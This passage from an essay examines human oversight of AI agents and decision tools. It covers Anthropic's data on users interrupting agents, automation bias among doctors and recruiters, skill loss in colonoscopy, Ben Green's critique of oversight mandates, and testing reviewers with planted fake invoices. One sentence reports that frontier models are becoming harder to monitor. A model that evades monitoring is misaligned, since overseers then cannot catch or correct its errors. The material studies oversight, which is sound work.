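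Anthropic prefers the reading that people stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. Another reading is that they become complacent and stop looking. A manager who trusts a new clerk after six months also moves from approving to watching, and few people would call that neglect. If the agent can undo most of its actions, stepping in late does little harm. Only 0.8% of the actions Anthropic sampled from its other customers' agents appeared to be irreversible.

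The rise in interruptions supports this reading, but not strongly. People who had stopped paying attention would have no reason to interrupt, but experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, which need more correction. When Claude classified the reasons for interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, but 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Neither number measures what share of dangerous actions people stopped. To measure that, researchers would have to plant errors in sessions without approvals, as Anthropic did with permission requests, and see who interrupts.

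The shift may also suit programming better than other work. Anthropic notes that people can test and compare software before they release it, while checking an agent's work in other fields may take as much expertise as doing it. For example, a clerk who lets an agent pay invoices and watches for problems may not notice that a payment went to the wrong account until the supplier asks for its money.

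Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This avoids Bainbridge's half-hour limit, because nobody has to watch. But it works only when the agent recognises that it is unsure, and in the Princeton tests agents did this unevenly. People who watch an agent also depend on what it shows them, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

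Anthropic argues from these findings that the law should focus on whether people can monitor the agent and step in, rather than require them to approve every action. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the test with dangerous commands supports its case against requiring approval for every action. The standard it proposes instead needs more evidence, because people who can step in may not do so in time.

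### Losing the skill to check

Lost skill takes longer to recover than reduced effort, which can return the next day. The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The fall was 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth.

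The 19 doctors were all experienced, so the fall was not due to beginners failing to learn. But the researchers did not assign the two periods at random, so the patients may have differed. The centres also carried out many more colonoscopies in the second period, so tiredness could explain some of the fall. Three months seems a short time to lose a skill that takes years to acquire. Perhaps the doctors had come to expect a highlight on the screen and searched less actively without one. If so, they might recover quickly after some practice without AI, which would be worth testing.

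Novices may never acquire the skill in the first place. The high-school students who did worse in exams after practising with unrestricted GPT-4 may be an example.

Bainbridge recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of specific responses. In the invoice office, a clerk could process one batch each week herself before seeing the agent's answers. The company would lose a few hours of leverage, but it could regularly measure how well she and the agent each do alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest it needs that measurement before it decides who should overrule whom.

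### Green's case against requiring oversight

If people are often poor supervisors, a law that requires supervision could do harm. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued this in 2022 after examining 41 policies that called for human oversight of such systems. In his view, people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, so the requirement gives a false sense of security and legitimises flawed systems that an agency might otherwise have had to fix or abandon. He argued that it also lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to the official who approved the output.

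Later experiments support the first step. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but the Pakistani doctors had trained for 20 hours and the European recruiters had received an explicit warning. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the Commission's experiment that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, by the researchers who ran the résumé experiment, likewise argues that policies calling for a human in the loop fall short.

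These experiments do not test whether oversight rules lead agencies to adopt worse systems. An agency with no such rule might use the same flawed system and leave nobody to appeal to. Green's point about blame seems stronger. If an official approves 200 recommendations a day and one turns out badly, she may be blamed because she signed it, even if nobody could have examined 200 files in a day.

People usually reply that a poor result shows the review was badly designed, and that a better design would help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* supports this with a trial of 72 doctors with AI training. The AI recommendations again contained deliberate errors in three of six cases, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of its recommendation for each case.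 They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is a useful gain from a simple change, and it fits the earlier finding that people need to know which cases to doubt. But the ratings behind the traffic light came from three other language models. If all three had made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light would have shown green, and doctors might have trusted the mistake even more. Adding information to the screen does not reliably help either. Across Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments, explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference.

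Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and to get public approval before they start. He did not propose dropping oversight. Someone who believes in better design can accept these requirements, because a good design should meet them. The disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof, and the record so far favours Green. A company or agency that relies on human reviewers should have to show that they catch errors.

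### Where review worked

Review improved decisions most clearly when the reviewer had information beyond the AI's verdict. The radiologists gained from clinical histories, and recruiters have gained from interviews. *Better Together* (Aka, 2025) reports two field experiments in which a language model interviewed job applicants and gave recruiters a report. The final interviewers did not know how candidates had been chosen. Candidates shortlisted with the AI reports passed the final interview 17.5 to 20 percentage points more often than those shortlisted from résumés alone. The standard errors were large (8.5 and 11.8 points), so the true gain could be much smaller. The gains were greatest for junior candidates, whose résumés contain the least information. However, three quarters of the applicants invited to an AI interview did not complete it.

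Reviewers also need to know how the system tends to fail. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. Poor sound makes its transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores. A recruiter who sees only a score of 41 cannot detect the problem, but one who knows about it can listen to the recordings with poor sound and skip most of the others.

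A person supervising AI must also be able to act on what she hears. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) treats a human in the loop as weak evidence of safety unless that person has the time, authority and information to correct the system. Participants in the European experiment asked for better guidance on when to override the AI, which suggests that many were unsure of their authority. A clerk whose manager complains about every delayed payment will learn not to delay payments, even if her job description allows her to.

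The same review recommends comparing at least four arrangements: a person alone, a person who sees the AI's prediction, a person who also sees the evidence for it, and a system that refers doubtful cases or asks for more information. In the invoice office, the company could divide a month's invoices among these arrangements, add some fakes of its own, and compare how many fakes each arrangement caught and how long the clerks took.

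Regular tests of this kind might also keep reviewers alert. Airports already use similar tests, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators awake, because they would stop trusting it. A company can avoid this loss of trust by telling clerks that some invoices are tests and identifying each test as soon as the clerk has decided. The test invoices would have to change as fraudsters found new methods and agents made new kinds of mistakes, or the clerks would learn to recognise little besides the tests.
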